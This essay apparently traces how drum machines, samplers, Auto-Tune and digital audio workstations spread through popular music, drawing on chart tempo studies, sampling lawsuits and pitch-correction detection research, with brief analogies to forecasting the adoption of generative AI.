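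The two columns have quite different histories. Strict time took over first, in a single year, and human drummers played most of it. Nine of the top fifteen songs of 1979 were disco records, and seven of those nine have CVs that indicate a click or a loop. On "I Will Survive" the listener hears a drummer but not the click. Sometimes the hidden click was a drum machine, as on Gary Wright's "Love Is Alive", where the drummer played along to a Rhythm Ace.

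Carter and von Appen find no audible drum machines in their top fifteens before 1982, so the few earlier songs below 0.2 must have other explanations. The Bee Gees' "Stayin' Alive", for instance, used a tape loop of a human drummer. By 1986 more than half of the songs were below 0.2. Many records combined machine and human drumming, such as the Police's "Every Breath You Take", where a machine played the kick drum and Stewart Copeland added the snare and cymbals.

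Human drummers also began to keep steadier time. Dalla Riva hears this in Def Leppard, whose drummer, Rick Allen, sounds looser on the early records than on the late-1980s hits. Counting records with a steady tempo therefore overestimates how many used a drum machine, though it is a fair guide to how far the machine's standard of timekeeping had spread. Measuring AI use from the style of a text may lead to a similar overestimate if people begin to write like the software.

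Other studies also found a decline in tempo variability, at roughly the same time. Carter and von Appen cite Stephen Roessner's analysis of all 1,098 *Billboard* number ones from 1955 to 2015, in which variability declined slowly throughout, with a decisive turn between 1976 and 1980. Condit-Schultz and Clark, in *Have we sold our souls to the drum machine?*, measured about 45,000 recordings and found a long decline in rock and country, apart from a rise in rock during the 1990s. They also tried to detect click tracks automatically but judged their method unreliable.

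Dalla Riva uses Spotify's confidence score for its estimate of each song's tempo. On Spotify's playlists of hits by decade, average confidence rises from 30 percent for the 1950s to 70 percent for the 1980s. This is weaker evidence, because a song with a shapeless introduction gets a low score no matter how its drums were made, and Condit-Schultz and Clark found many errors in Spotify's beat data.

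### The British hump and the break of 1983

Matthias Mauch's *Anatomy of the UK Charts. Part 3* (2011) analysed thousands of recordings from the UK singles chart for the music website Last.fm. His software rated a track as regular if its rhythm changed little from one 16-second section to the next. The share of very regular tracks rose noticeably around the start of the 1980s and fell again in the mid-1990s.

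Mauch marked the release of the CR-78 and the LM-1 on his graph and called the match a "striking coincidence", but said he couldn't prove a connection. He also found an unusual number of songs at around 120 beats per minute. From 1982 to 1991, the share of tracks between 116 and 124 was 5.5 to 8.1 percentage points higher than in other years. He first thought songwriters had left their machines on the default setting of 120. He came to prefer the explanation that people simply danced to this tempo, after reading a 1988 guide by the pop group the KLF on how to write hits and finding that listeners were most likely to tag songs near 120 as "dance".

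Mauch suggests that regularity fell in British music in the 1990s either because people had tired of very regular music or because drum machines had got better at varied rhythms. The American tempo data favour the second explanation, which would mean that British producers had not given up their machines. In 1994 and 1995, when regularity was already falling in Britain, between two-thirds and four-fifths of the biggest American hits had a tempo as steady as a machine's.

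The two measures can give different results because they record different things. A beat that changes every few bars counts as irregular in Mauch's measure even if a computer plays it in perfect time. The comparison spans two countries, so it isn't conclusive, but a fall in regularity is poor evidence that producers had stopped using the tool.

Mauch also co-wrote the largest study of the American charts, *The Evolution of Popular Music* (Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues, 2015). He and his colleagues measured harmony and timbre (the character of the sound) in about 17,000 songs from the *Billboard* Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010. They found three periods when the charts changed unusually fast, around 1964, 1983 and 1991.

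The evidence is mixed on whether the second marks the arrival of the drum machine. In a talk for Serious Science, co-author Armand Leroi credits the drum machine and the synthesizer with flattening the whole musical landscape, though he puts the date at 1981. But according to Intagliata's report on the same research, *Pop Music Gets Its Fossil Record Analyzed*, the sounds that rose in the 1980s included aggressive guitars, which no drum machine makes, as well as "percussive" sounds. Songs were most alike in 1986.

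*Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music* (2019) links the 1983 break to disco, new wave and hard rock. *The evolution of inharmonicity and noisiness in contemporary popular music* (2024) describes a general shift from acoustic instruments to heavily processed studio sound between 1961 and 1986. The 1983 break falls between the year drum machines were first audible in the top fifteen and the year they passed half of it, so it fits the tempo data. The break alone can't date the adoption of drum machines, because it reflects how fast styles were changing, and they were changing for several reasons.

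### Dating the curve

The tempo counts give the following dates for the biggest American hits.

| Group of tools | Passes 10% | Passes 50% | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any timekeeping aid | 1976 | 1979 | 87% in 1990 and 1995 |
| Drum machine, sequencer or loop | 1982 | 1986 | 80% in 1995, the last year measured |

The second row starts in 1982 because that is the first year in which Carter and von Appen report an audible drum machine, although two songs from 1980 are below 0.2. The two songs out of fifteen with a drum machine in 1982 are "Don't You Want Me" by the Human League, which uses an LM-1, and "I Can't Go for That."

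Drum machines therefore took about four years to go from their first appearances in top hits to a majority of them, but the time from invention depends on which machine we count from. They reached half of the top fifteen in 1986, which was 27 years after the Wurlitzer Sideman of 1959, eight after the CR-78, and six after the LM-1 and the TR-808. The preset boxes were affordable and needed no training, so they are reasonable starting points under the rule for choosing a start date before looking at sales. But 1980 is the better start for a tool that does what producers want, because they could not write their own patterns on the preset boxes. A working musician could also afford a TR-808.

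Neither date is exact, because each song counts for nearly seven percentage points and there are no data for the years between the sampled ones. If the fifteen songs of 1986 were a random draw from that year's hits, eight out of fifteen would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 30 to 75 percent. Grouping the years gives steadier figures. Songs below 0.2 make up 7 percent of the sample for 1976–1980, 35 percent for 1982–1988 and 68 percent for 1990–1995. The 10–90 time was at least 13 years, but it can't be calculated exactly because the share of machine-like songs had not reached 90 percent by 1995.

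The peak is the least certain of the three dates. Regularity in the British charts was high through the 1980s and fell in the mid-1990s. A Los Angeles Times graphic of the American data dates the end of the drum machine's dominance to around 1990, based on the decline of one group of sounds. The share of machine-like songs has no lasting peak by 1995, only dips in 1988 and 1992. Carter and von Appen attribute the 1992 dip to the arrival of alternative rock acts such as the Red Hot Chili Peppers, the revival of older rock musicians such as Eric Clapton, and country music's entry into the Hot 100. All of these changed which songs were popular without requiring any musician to stop using drum machines.

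The tempo measure also becomes less informative after about 1990. Computer sequencing was replacing separate drum machines, and Hein notes in *What is tempo?* that rock and country musicians now often play to a click or correct the timing afterwards. A steady tempo in a recent song shows that somebody used a timekeeping tool, but not which one.

The TR-808 is the clearest case of a tool whose use kept growing after its sales ended. Roland stopped making it in 1983, and for a few years second-hand ones were cheap, reportedly around $100, which put them within reach of young hip-hop and dance producers who could never have afforded an LM-1. A sales curve would fall to zero by 1984, but Dalla Riva hears the 808 on Whitney Houston's "I Wanna Dance with Somebody" (1987), Usher's "Yeah!" (2004) and Drake's "God's Plan" (2018). By 2018, producers mostly got the sound from samples and software copies.

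## When courts change the curve: samplers

Samplers let producers use the sound of an 808 without owning the machine. Copyright owners repeatedly sued sampler users, so of the five histories, the sampler's is the best evidence of how court rulings can affect a diffusion curve.

### From the Fairlight to the Akai

Peter Vogel and Kim Ryrie designed the Fairlight CMI to reproduce acoustic instruments by digital synthesis. Sampling was a secondary concern, according to Paul Harkins, who studies music technology. Peter Gabriel and Kate Bush instead used the machine to record everyday sounds, while Afrika Bambaataa and Arthur Baker experimented with its library of ready-made sounds. Only stars and well-funded studios could afford the Fairlight. The Emulator, which E-mu Systems launched in 1981, cost roughly $8,000 to $10,000, still too much for most working musicians.

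Sampler prices then fell as memory chips got cheaper. Ensoniq's Mirage, a sampling keyboard, sold for under $2,000 in the mid-1980s. E-mu's SP-1200 (1987), a drum machine that could play the user's own samples, cost about $3,000. Akai's MPC60 (1988), which combined a sampler, a sequencer and drum pads, cost about $5,000. An adoption curve that starts when ordinary musicians could afford a sampler would start around 1985, six years after the Fairlight. In *All Samples Cleared!*, McLeish (2020) dates hip-hop's move to digital samplers to the same year, beginning with the producer Marley Marl.

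Musicians used sampling to imitate instruments and to quote other people's records. The first use spread quietly. Kurzweil's K250 of 1984 played recordings of real instruments from memory chips and cost $10,000, and the Bob Moog Foundation's *Timeline of Synthesis, Part 3* puts its sales at almost 4,000 in six years. Korg's M1 of 1988, a much cheaper keyboard that also played stored samples, sold almost 250,000 in nearly seven years, more than the DX7. M1 owners could not record their own samples, so a count of samplers sold would leave them out. They also needed no licences, because the sounds came with the keyboard.

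Most quotation was by hip-hop producers, who looped a drum break or a bass line from an old record and built a new song on it. At first many didn't ask permission. Boogie Down Productions sampled AC/DC's "Back in Black" for "Dope Beat" in 1987, and its rapper KRS-One never learned why AC/DC didn't sue, according to *The Golden Age of Sampling* (McLeod and DiCola, 2016). By 1988, about three years after the clock start, 85 percent of the charting hip-hop songs that McLeish examined contained samples.

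### Three American rulings

Some owners of old records complained, and the parties settled out of court, as De La Soul did with the Turtles and MC Hammer did with Rick James. McLeish explains that both sides were wary of a sweeping judgment.

In December 1991, a federal court ruled on sampling in *Grand Upright v. Warner*. The rapper Biz Markie had looped four bars of Gilbert O'Sullivan's ballad "Alone Again (Naturally)" and sung its refrain. *All Samples Cleared!* (Brandão Saúde, 2020) reports that Markie's side wrote to O'Sullivan's brother in July 1991 to ask permission, and that Warner released the song in August without waiting for a reply. Judge Kevin Thomas Duffy opened his opinion with "Thou shalt not steal", found infringement and referred the case for criminal prosecution. He offered little copyright analysis, and a trial judge's opinion doesn't bind other courts. But record companies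 feared similar judgments and made licences a condition of release. Some set up departments to clear samples. Others wrote contracts that made artists responsible for clearing them and let the label reclaim its advance if they failed.

Clearing a sample takes permission from both the owner of the recording, usually a label, and the owner of the composition. Either can refuse. The law firm McPherson LLP (2014) gives typical advances of $5,000 to $10,000 for the recording alone, plus a royalty of two to seven cents per copy sold. At those rates, the recording advances would total $10,000 to $20,000 for a song with two samples, and $115,000 to $230,000 for Public Enemy's "Night of the Living Baseheads" (1988), in which McLeish identified 23. Royalties on the Public Enemy song would add $0.46 to $1.61 per copy. *A Call For Change in Copyright Law* (Willey, 2014) cites estimates by McLeod and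 DiCola that under modern licensing Public Enemy would lose $4.47 on each copy of *Fear of a Black Planet*, and the Beastie Boys $7.87 on each copy of *Paul's Boutique*.

*Bridgeport v. Dimension Films* (2005) extended the need for a licence to even the smallest samples. N.W.A. had taken a two-second guitar chord from Funkadelic, lowered its pitch and looped it in "100 Miles and Runnin'". Copyright law normally ignores copying too slight to matter, known as *de minimis* copying. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, Ohio, Kentucky and Michigan, held that this defence never applies to sound recordings. Garnett quotes the court's summary: "Get a license or do not sample."

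In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016) the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, disagreed. Madonna's "Vogue" contained a horn hit lasting under a quarter of a second, and the judges found it too trivial to infringe. The Bob Moog Foundation also lists "Vogue" among the hits that used the Korg M1, so the record contains both sampled instrument sounds and a quotation from another recording. Only the quotation led to a lawsuit. The ruling probably saved labels little money, because they also sell records in Tennessee, and a modest licence fee is cheap compared with the damages they would risk there. Carter notes in *Statutorily Stifling* that statutory damages run from $750 to $150,000.

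### Kraftwerk's two seconds

The longest dispute concerns a 1997 track, "Nur mir" by the rapper Sabrina Setlur, in which the producer Moses Pelham looped about two seconds of Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" (1977) without permission. After years in the German courts, the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to Lacourt's summary (2026, in *CJEU*), the court ruled in 2019 that an unlicensed sample infringes the record producer's rights unless the new track makes it unrecognisable to the ear.

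The court ruled again on 14 April 2026, this time on "pastiche", an exception that lets artists use protected work without permission. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU Clarifies the 'Pastiche' Exception Under EU Copyright Law*, the new work must recall the old one, differ from it perceptibly, and use the borrowed elements in a recognisable artistic dialogue with it. The sampler need not have intended a pastiche, as long as a listener who knows the source can recognise one.

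European producers can therefore use a sample freely if nobody can recognise it, or if it clearly comments on its source. A recognisable loop that only supplies a good beat still needs a licence. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* calls the ruling only a "partial closure", and the court left German judges to apply the test to "Nur mir". It is too early to see any effect on licence fees, and a label that wants certainty will probably keep paying for licences.

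### Counting samples across 1991

McLeish counted the samples in 307 hip-hop songs from the years around *Grand Upright*. She chose about 50 songs for each year from 1988 to 1993 from *Billboard*'s pop, R&B and rap charts, and identified their samples by ear and with WhoSampled, a user-compiled database. She also counted interpolations, passages of old songs that musicians re-record in the studio, which need permission only for the composition. For comparison, she gives figures from the musicologist Amanda Sewell, who had studied albums by five famous acts, including Public Enemy and De La Soul.

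| Year | Samples per song | Interpolations per song | Songs with no sample | Samples per song, Sewell's five acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.22 | 0.58 | 15% | 1.7 |
| 1989 | 3.88 | 0.62 | 11% | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 4.45 | 0.72 | 11% | 4.0 |
| 1991 | 4.31 | 0.55 | 10% | 2.7 |
| 1992 | 3.16 | 0.71 | 14% | 2.5 |
| 1993 | 2.54 | 1.21 | 6% | 1.9 |

The average number of samples per song fell by 43 percent between 1990 and 1993, but the share of songs with at least one sample was higher in 1993 than in any earlier year. Most of the fall came from a few songs with very many samples. In 1990, nine of the 47 songs had ten or more samples and accounted for about half of the year's total. The other 38 averaged at most 2.8, little more than the average for all songs in 1993, when no song had more than seven. Producers kept the loops underneath the beat and mainly gave up the short bursts of sound they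 had scattered over it, which dropped from 26 to 7 percent of all samples.

They also replayed more. Samples and interpolations together came to 3.80 per song in 1988 and 3.75 in 1993, so hip-hop was borrowing about as much as before but paying for fewer recordings.

The timing makes it hard to attribute all of this to the ruling. The five acts Sewell studied cut their sampling by a third in 1991, before the ruling, perhaps because the earlier settlements had frightened them. But with only five acts, the average also depends on which of them released an album that year. Taste was changing too. Dr. Dre's *The Chronic*, released in December 1992, made smooth synthesizer lines and replayed funk fashionable, and Dre liked replaying partly because it gave him control over each instrument. McLeish concludes in a later article, *Hip-hop sampling aesthetics and the legacy of Grand Upright v. Warner*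 (2023), that the lawsuit was probably not the only cause but played an important part.

Watson (2024), in *Copyright and the Production of Hip Hop Music*, reaches a similar result with a separate dataset. Sampling fell significantly after the 1991 decision because songs contained fewer samples, while the chance that a song used any samples hardly changed. Brandão Saúde seems to contradict both. In 16 of *Billboard*'s weekly hip-hop and R&B charts, each with 50 songs, she found that the average number of samples per chart rose from 48 before the ruling to 63 after it.

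Much of that conflict comes from how she counted samples and which songs were on her chart. Her totals include interpolations, whose share rose from 19 to 26 percent. WhoSampled also had no information on about 16 songs per chart before the ruling and 11 after it, so the earlier charts appear to have fewer samples than they did. Without the undocumented songs and the interpolations, there were roughly 1.1 direct samples per song before the ruling and 1.2 after. That is close to no change, and she found no causal effect. Her chart also mixes rap with R&B, so it had fewer dense collages to begin with.

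### Who still sampled, and what

Watson found that, of the artists he could observe, the most prominent cut back on sampling the most, perhaps because they were the most tempting to sue. This is the opposite of what we would expect if licence fees left sampling to the rich. Brandão Saúde also looked for a shift toward the major labels, which could better afford lawyers, but could not attribute one to the ruling. These counts are based on charts, however, so they can't settle whether poorer musicians were priced out. They miss newcomers who never charted because their label shelved a song over an uncleared sample.

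There is better evidence that the choice of records changed. Watson found that producers drew on a less diverse range of music after the decision. McLeish found that loops of a whole band rose from 22 percent of samples in 1991 to 30 percent in 1993. If a label was going to pay for one licence, it made sense to buy something listeners would know. *Copyright Protection and Cumulative Creation* estimates that musicians use early twentieth-century works under copyright less than half as often as they would if the works were free to use. This suggests that the cost of permission affects what people borrow, though it isn't evidence about 1991.

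Dense sampling might have faded even without Judge Duffy's ruling, since cover versions declined despite being the easiest form of borrowing to license. In the United States anyone may record a cover of a released song for a set fee, and the songwriter can't refuse. Yet covers fell from 32 percent of American number ones in the Hot 100's first era to 3 percent in a later one, according to Can't Get Much Higher's *Mix a Little Bit of Ah Ah*.

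Sampling later spread through pop while becoming less common in hip-hop, the genre that had made it famous. Hypebot's *The State of Sampling* (2019) puts the share of *Billboard*'s top 100 songs with samples at 14 percent in 2008 and 20 percent in 2018. Tracklib's *State of Sampling* (2019) reports samples in 32 percent of that year's biggest hip-hop songs, against around 90 percent of McLeish's songs from the early 1990s. Tracklib sells sample licences and counts in its own way, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that wide is probably real. *Bridgeport* and cheap software instruments may each have contributed to the decline in hip-hop, but these figures can't separate their effects.

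### What one case can support

A forecaster in January 1992 who thought of the sampler as the machine behind Public Enemy's collages would have predicted its decline and been right only about the collages. Forecasters should have expected most charting hip-hop songs to still contain a sample two years later. The ruling didn't affect sampled instruments, so they needed no separate forecast. Forecasts about a tool under legal attack should therefore treat its survival, its price and the way people use it as separate questions. For instance, the lawsuits against AI music companies could make song generators more expensive or change their training data without much reducing the number of people who use them.

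The sampler gives little help with how likely that outcome is. A simple rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of an event that has happened s times in n cases as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession treats every probability as equally plausible before the first case. With one tool that survived an adverse ruling, it puts the chance that the next one survives at (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67 percent. But the 90 percent range around that estimate runs from 22 to 97 percent, which rules out very little. The sampler is also not a random draw, since it was included partly because it survived. Adding one contrary case, such as the file-sharing service Napster, which shut down in 2001 after a copyright injunction, lowers the estimate to 50 percent. Napster is a doubtful counterexample, though, because its users kept swapping songs through other services.

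## Software tools: Auto-Tune and the digital audio workstation

Lawsuits made it expensive to sample old records, but nobody needed a licence to correct a singer's pitch or to record onto a computer. Unlike the three earlier tools, Auto-Tune and the digital audio workstation are also software. A company can copy a program at almost no cost, which ought to help it spread quickly, and generative AI also reaches its users as software. The spread of these two tools is harder to date than that of the hardware, though, because listeners usually can't hear when either was used.

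### How Auto-Tune moves a note

Andy Hildebrand, an engineer who had processed seismic data for the oil industry, invented Auto-Tune and described how it works in a patent, *Pitch detection and intonation correction apparatus and method*. A sung vowel makes a sound wave that repeats many times a second, and the rate of repetition is its pitch. The software first finds the period, the length of one repetition. It receives the signal as 44,100 samples (measurements) a second, so a note that repeats 430 times a second (430 Hz) has a period of about 102.56 samples.

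Simple ways of finding the period, such as timing the moments when the wave crosses zero, fail on voices because a complex wave can cross zero several times in one cycle. Hildebrand's method compares each stretch of the wave with the stretch just before it. For a trial period of L samples, the comparison amounts to

D(L) = Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋ₗ)²

where xⱼ is one sample, xⱼ₋ₗ is the sample L places earlier, and the sum runs over the latest L samples. When L matches the true period, each sample has almost the same value as the one a full cycle before it, and D falls close to zero.

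This is a form of autocorrelation, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. Hildebrand reduced the load by updating running totals and by first searching only one sample in eight. This first search covers pitches from about 50 to 2,756 Hz, more than an octave above a soprano's high C. The software then tracks the singer's pitch using all the samples, but it tests only a few periods close to the last one it found.

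The user chooses a scale, and the software shifts the pitch toward the note in it closest to the one sung. Suppose the singer produces 430 Hz, which has a period of about 102.56 samples, and the scale includes the A at 440 Hz, which has a period of about 100.23. Dividing 102.56 by 100.23 gives 1.023, so the software reads through the recording at 1.023 times the normal rate, which raises the pitch by the same factor. The singer supplied 430 cycles a second and the corrected note needs 440, so the software repeats ten cycles each second to keep the note at its original length. If the singer is sharp, it drops cycles instead.

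The retune speed controls how abruptly the correction arrives. Human voices slide from note to note, so the patented design smooths the ratio over time. A simple formula for this kind of smoothing is

new ratio = d × old ratio + (1 − d) × target ratio

where d is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. The design in the patent updates the ratio 8,820 times a second. With d = 0.999, it closes nine-tenths of the gap in about a quarter of a second, and with d = 0.99 in about 26 milliseconds. With d = 0 the ratio jumps at once, and a slide between two notes turns into a staircase. On the commercial product, the user turned a dial from 1, the fastest, to 10, the slowest. Bunk's *How Auto-Tune Revolutionized the Sound of Popular Music*, an extract from a 2018 Pitchfork essay, quotes Hildebrand as saying that he added a zero setting "just for kicks".

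### From quiet repair to "Believe"

Auto-Tune went on sale in 1997. Daley (2015) notes in *Off The Record* that it was a plug-in, or add-on program, for Pro Tools. Its early users were therefore mostly engineers who already recorded on a computer, and they used it to repair stray notes. In a 2004 interview that NPR replayed in *25 years ago, Cher released a song that would change the sound*, Hildebrand said a singer's first take is often the best. Auto-Tune let the producer fix that take instead of asking for another.

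Cher's "Believe", released in October 1998, spent seven weeks at number one in Britain and also reached number one in the United States. Her producers set Auto-Tune's retune speed to its fastest, which made the voice jump from note to note in a way few listeners had heard before. MusicRadar's *I was kind of playing around with the Auto-Tune, as it's called* recounts that one of them, Mark Taylor, told the magazine *Sound On Sound* in 1999 that he had used a Digitech Talker, a foot pedal that gives a voice a synthetic tone. He admitted only later that it was Auto-Tune, so a history based on the trade press of 1999 would have left out the best-known Auto-Tune record.

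For several years the audible effect was a novelty. Then T-Pain, a singer and rapper, heard it on a Jennifer Lopez remix and made it his trademark on his first album in 2005. He had a run of top-ten hits with it, and Kanye West used it on nearly every track of *808s & Heartbreak* (2008). Critics and some rappers attacked the sound around 2009, but the hostility faded. Many rappers now record with the effect running in their headphones, and the producer may never receive an untreated vocal.

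Quiet pitch correction and the audible Auto-Tune effect have separate diffusion curves. A forecaster can roughly trace the audible effect by listening to songs on the charts. Quiet correction has a firm start date of 1997, but there is no comparable way to trace its later uptake.

### Why hidden use defeats measurement

As with the synthesizer, a count made by ear misses any use of a tool that listeners cannot hear. The share of songs on which listeners notice the tool equals the share that use it multiplied by the fraction of those uses that are audible. Suppose that 40 percent of hits used pitch correction in one year and a quarter of those uses were audible. Listeners would notice it on 10 percent of hits. If 90 percent of hits used it ten years later and one use in nine was audible, listeners would again notice it on 10 percent and conclude that its use had not changed.

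Rival programs make listening even less reliable, because someone who has learned to recognise Auto-Tune's sound may not notice a voice tuned with another program. According to The Conversation, amateurs and professionals now use one such program, Celemony's Melodyne, across many genres. Carter and von Appen also used Melodyne to draw the tempo maps for their study of tempo variability in *Billboard* hits.

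Asking people whether they use a tool doesn't reliably measure its uptake either. An article in Canadian Audiologist describes engineers who said they would never use Auto-Tune while they were secretly correcting pitches. In 2010 the recording engineer Des McKinney listed ten recordings on which he believed he could hear it, including Avril Lavigne's "Complicated". BBC News, in *How commonplace is auto-tune?*, noted that none of the artists had openly admitted to altering their vocals. People who use AI in their work can have the same reason not to disclose it.

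Some engineers also try to hide their use of pitch correction. *A Brief History of Auto-Tune* (Marshall, 2014) describes one who tuned the vocals of a band with a rough, garage-rock reputation. He left them slightly imperfect, but the band complained that they sounded too good. He would not consider leaving the vocals untuned. He did the job again and pulled some notes out of tune to cover the larger corrections. A listener would have taken the finished record for an untreated performance.

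### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

Writers often estimate this hidden use anyway, usually at about 90 percent of pop songs. According to a 2022 student website at the University of Richmond, roughly 90 percent of pop songs use "some type of voice modulation technology". The website offers no data and cites only "Clayton, 26". This is probably *Uproot* (2016), a book on music and digital culture by Jace Clayton, who talked about Auto-Tune in NPR's *In 'Uproot,' A DJ Traces Modern Music's Tangled Family Tree* (2016). The website's wording is also broader than the usual claim, because voice modulation could include vocoders and other effects that don't correct pitch.

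A higher figure, 99 percent, is easier to trace. Daniel Griffiths, then editor of the magazine *Future Music*, told BBC News in 2010 that auto-tune was "pretty much used in 99% of recorded music now". He was relying on engineers, who had told him that it was on the mixing desk all the time and that an artist who wanted it could just flick the switch. Four years later Marshall, a doctoral student researching recording studios, repeated the number as a ballpark estimate and warned that exact figures were hard to come by. The essay that Bunk reprinted is also cautious, saying only that "some speculate" that the share is 99 percent. *Dream machine* (2026), an account of how earlier music technologies won acceptance, gives no number and says that Auto-Tune is on every pop vocal.

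Griffiths can't have been literally right, since recorded music includes orchestras and instrumental dance tracks. The engineers were also telling him about availability, and a tool can be available in every studio yet go unused on many records. Later versions narrowed the claim from recorded music to pop songs, and most of them use one brand name for every pitch-correction program.

In 2008 Stereophile's *The Specter Haunting Pop Music*, a comment on a *New Yorker* article, described pitch correction as "used almost universally" in contemporary pop. In 2013 the Christian Science Monitor's *Making 'bad' notes better* reported its use on nearly every contemporary vocal recording. These writers were drawing on the same small group of studio engineers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It is still reasonable to infer that more than half of commercial pop vocals had some correction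 by 2008, but nobody has a good basis for saying whether the share was 70 percent or 95.

### Looking for pitch correction in the sound

Software might detect Auto-Tune that listeners miss. In *Spectrogram-Based Detection of Auto-Tuned Vocals in Music Recordings*, Gohari, Bestagini and colleagues (2024) describe a detector they built, and they knew of no earlier attempt. Their program separates the voice from the accompaniment, cuts the vocal into ten-second segments and turns each into a spectrogram, a picture of how its frequencies change over time. A neural network trained on pairs of tuned and untuned clips then estimates whether each segment is tuned.

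The four variants of the detector correctly classified 91 to 95 percent of segments from 50 test songs, each in a tuned and an untuned version. A program designed to spot faked speech classified 79 percent correctly. Heavy MP3 compression reduced the detector's accuracy to between 81 and 88 percent.

These results don't show that the method can measure pitch correction in the charts. Gohari and colleagues made the tuned versions themselves by moving the voice to the nearest semitone at every moment, which is close to Auto-Tune's zero setting. They acknowledge that the data included no vocals that professionals had tuned by hand. The "untuned" versions came from professionally recorded songs, and some of those vocals may already have been lightly corrected. The team also tried the method on a few real songs, with encouraging results, but did not estimate how common tuning is.

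A small calculation shows how far wrong a chart survey with such a detector could go. The best variant caught 96.75 percent of tuned segments and wrongly flagged about 7.2 percent of untuned ones. If those rates held everywhere, a researcher could correct for the errors:

true share = (flagged share − 0.072) / (0.9675 − 0.072)

Suppose that 90 percent of hit vocals are tuned, but so lightly that the detector catches only 30 percent of them. It would flag about 28 percent of songs. With that figure, the formula would estimate that about 23 percent of songs are tuned, when the right answer is 90. The detector needs testing on subtle professional tuning before anyone can use it to date Auto-Tune's spread.

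Large studies of singing don't show how Auto-Tune spread. Georgieva, Ripollés and McFee, in *The Changing Sound of Music*, measured 145,912 vocal tracks from 1955 to 2010 and found that pitch varied slightly less over time. They weren't trying to detect pitch correction, and a linear trend over 55 years can't show whether anything changed in 1997, when Auto-Tune was released. Their measure adds up how far the voice's pitch moves, so a two-semitone slide scores the same whether it is smooth or stepped. It would detect Auto-Tune removing the wobble from held notes, but not the stepped pitch changes on "Believe".

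A closer parallel to the tempo test for drum machines would be to measure how far sung notes lie from the exact semitones of a keyboard. *F0 analysis of Ghanaian pop singing reveals progressive alignment with equal temperament* (2023) did this for one singer, Daddy Lumba, and found that his notes moved closer to those semitones over three decades. But a singer who works for years with electronic instruments tuned to exact semitones may learn to sing that way without Auto-Tune, much as drummers came to play more like drum machines.

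### Pro Tools and the first hard-disk number one

The digital audio workstation took longer than Auto-Tune to become a finished product. Production Expert's *The History Of Pro Tools* and the recording magazine Mix give launch prices for the Digidesign products. The table also includes Apple's GarageBand.

| Year | Product | What it did | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Sound Designer | edited sounds for samplers | $995 |
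| 1989 | Sound Tools | recorded and edited two tracks | $3,995 |
| 1991 | Pro Tools | recorded and mixed on 4 to 16 channels | from $5,995 |
| 2004 | GarageBand | recorded and mixed many tracks, with built-in instruments | $49 as part of a bundle, free with a new Mac |

The 1991 price of Pro Tools did not include the computer. A suitable Macintosh with an 80-megabyte hard disk cost another $6,700, so the smallest system came to about $12,700. That was some $9,300 in 1983 dollars, nearly five times the price of a DX7 synthesizer. Much of the money went on hardware, because computers of the time needed extra circuit boards to handle sound, so people could not spread Pro Tools just by copying a disk.

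Pro Tools was still cheap by studio standards. EAR, a dealer that sold it in the American Southwest, recalls that professional tape machines alone cost $4,000 to $25,000 and that smaller studios and production companies bought Pro Tools right away. Higher-end users waited a few more years for the sound quality to improve. Gizmodo reports that much of the industry dismissed Pro Tools at first.

Digidesign led the hard-disk recording market early. Lehrman (1992), in *Digidesign Pro Tools*, repeats the company's claim that Sound Tools had outsold all other hard-disk recording systems combined. After Digidesign merged with the video-editing company Avid in the mid-1990s, Paul White of *Sound On Sound* wrote that its hardware was the backbone of most Macintosh-based hard-disk systems. Neither statement shows what share of all studios recorded on hard disk. A company can hold 90 percent of a market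 that few people have entered, as Moog did in 1970.

Ricky Martin's "Livin' La Vida Loca" (1999) is the usual milestone for the digital audio workstation. Mix magazine called it the first number one made entirely on a hard-disk system. Its producer, Desmond Child, recorded it at his three-room studio in Miami, where musicians still played the guitar and trumpets live into the computer. In MusicRadar's *We called it Slow Tools*, Child remembers 19 breakdowns a day and calls the song the first all-digital number one. That description is too broad, because Dire Straits had recorded "Money for Nothing", an American number one in 1985, on digital tape. The narrower claim about hard disks appears to be right, though much of the later coverage relies on Child's own account.

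The 1999 date is also easy to misuse, because a record counts toward this milestone only if its makers used no tape at any stage, and many earlier hits probably passed through a computer for editing. The milestone therefore came late in the adoption of workstations but early in the shift to using them exclusively. One song can't show what share of producers had switched.

The spread of Auto-Tune gives an indirect way to date the move of professional pop production to computers. Most engineers ran it as a plug-in inside a workstation, and although a stand-alone hardware version existed, pitch correction could hardly have been nearly universal unless workstations were too. If the 2008 description of pop is roughly right, most professional pop production had moved to computers by then. The majority probably switched between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, but this is an inference, and a forecaster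 should allow several years of error on either side.

Recordings add little evidence of how widely these tools were used. In *The Vocal Eras Tour*, Georgieva, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) timed singers' entries on 88,357 tracks from 1965 to 2010 and found them moving closer to the beat, possibly because of digital editing. But the steadier beat of the click tracks and drum machines that singers had followed since the late 1970s could have had the same effect.

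### What happened to commercial studios

Cheap workstations took business from studios that rented rooms by the day. If a studio charged $1,500 a day, an artist or producer could recover the cost of the 1991 system and its computer by avoiding about nine days of rental. The buyer still needed microphones, a quiet room and someone who could use the equipment, but a hit like Child's no longer required a hired studio. Auto-Tune also cut studio hours. Hildebrand, quoted by Marshall, said studios used to spend a lot of time getting singers on pitch. Now singers could concentrate on the emotion and go home, leaving the engineer to correct the notes.

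Several famous studios closed in the following years. The Hit Factory shut its main New York building in 2005, Sony closed its Manhattan studios in 2007, and Olympic Studios in London closed in 2009. This list isn't enough to calculate a closure rate, because it doesn't include the total number of studios. It also leaves out the small studios that people opened around a computer.

The digital audio workstation probably contributed to the closure of recording studios, but the dates alone can't show how much. American revenue from recorded music fell by more than half between 1999 and 2009, as listeners swapped files and then bought single tracks instead of albums. Labels with less money booked less studio time, whatever equipment the studios had. Rising property prices also gave studio owners in New York and London a reason to sell.

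The software also created some work. Marshall describes vocal producers who specialise in polishing performances, and writes that tuning vocals, fixing their timing and assembling them from several takes had become standard skills for an engineer. Total engineering hours could have risen while the number of large studios fell. An analyst who inferred job losses from the workstation's adoption curve could therefore be wrong even about whether employment fell.

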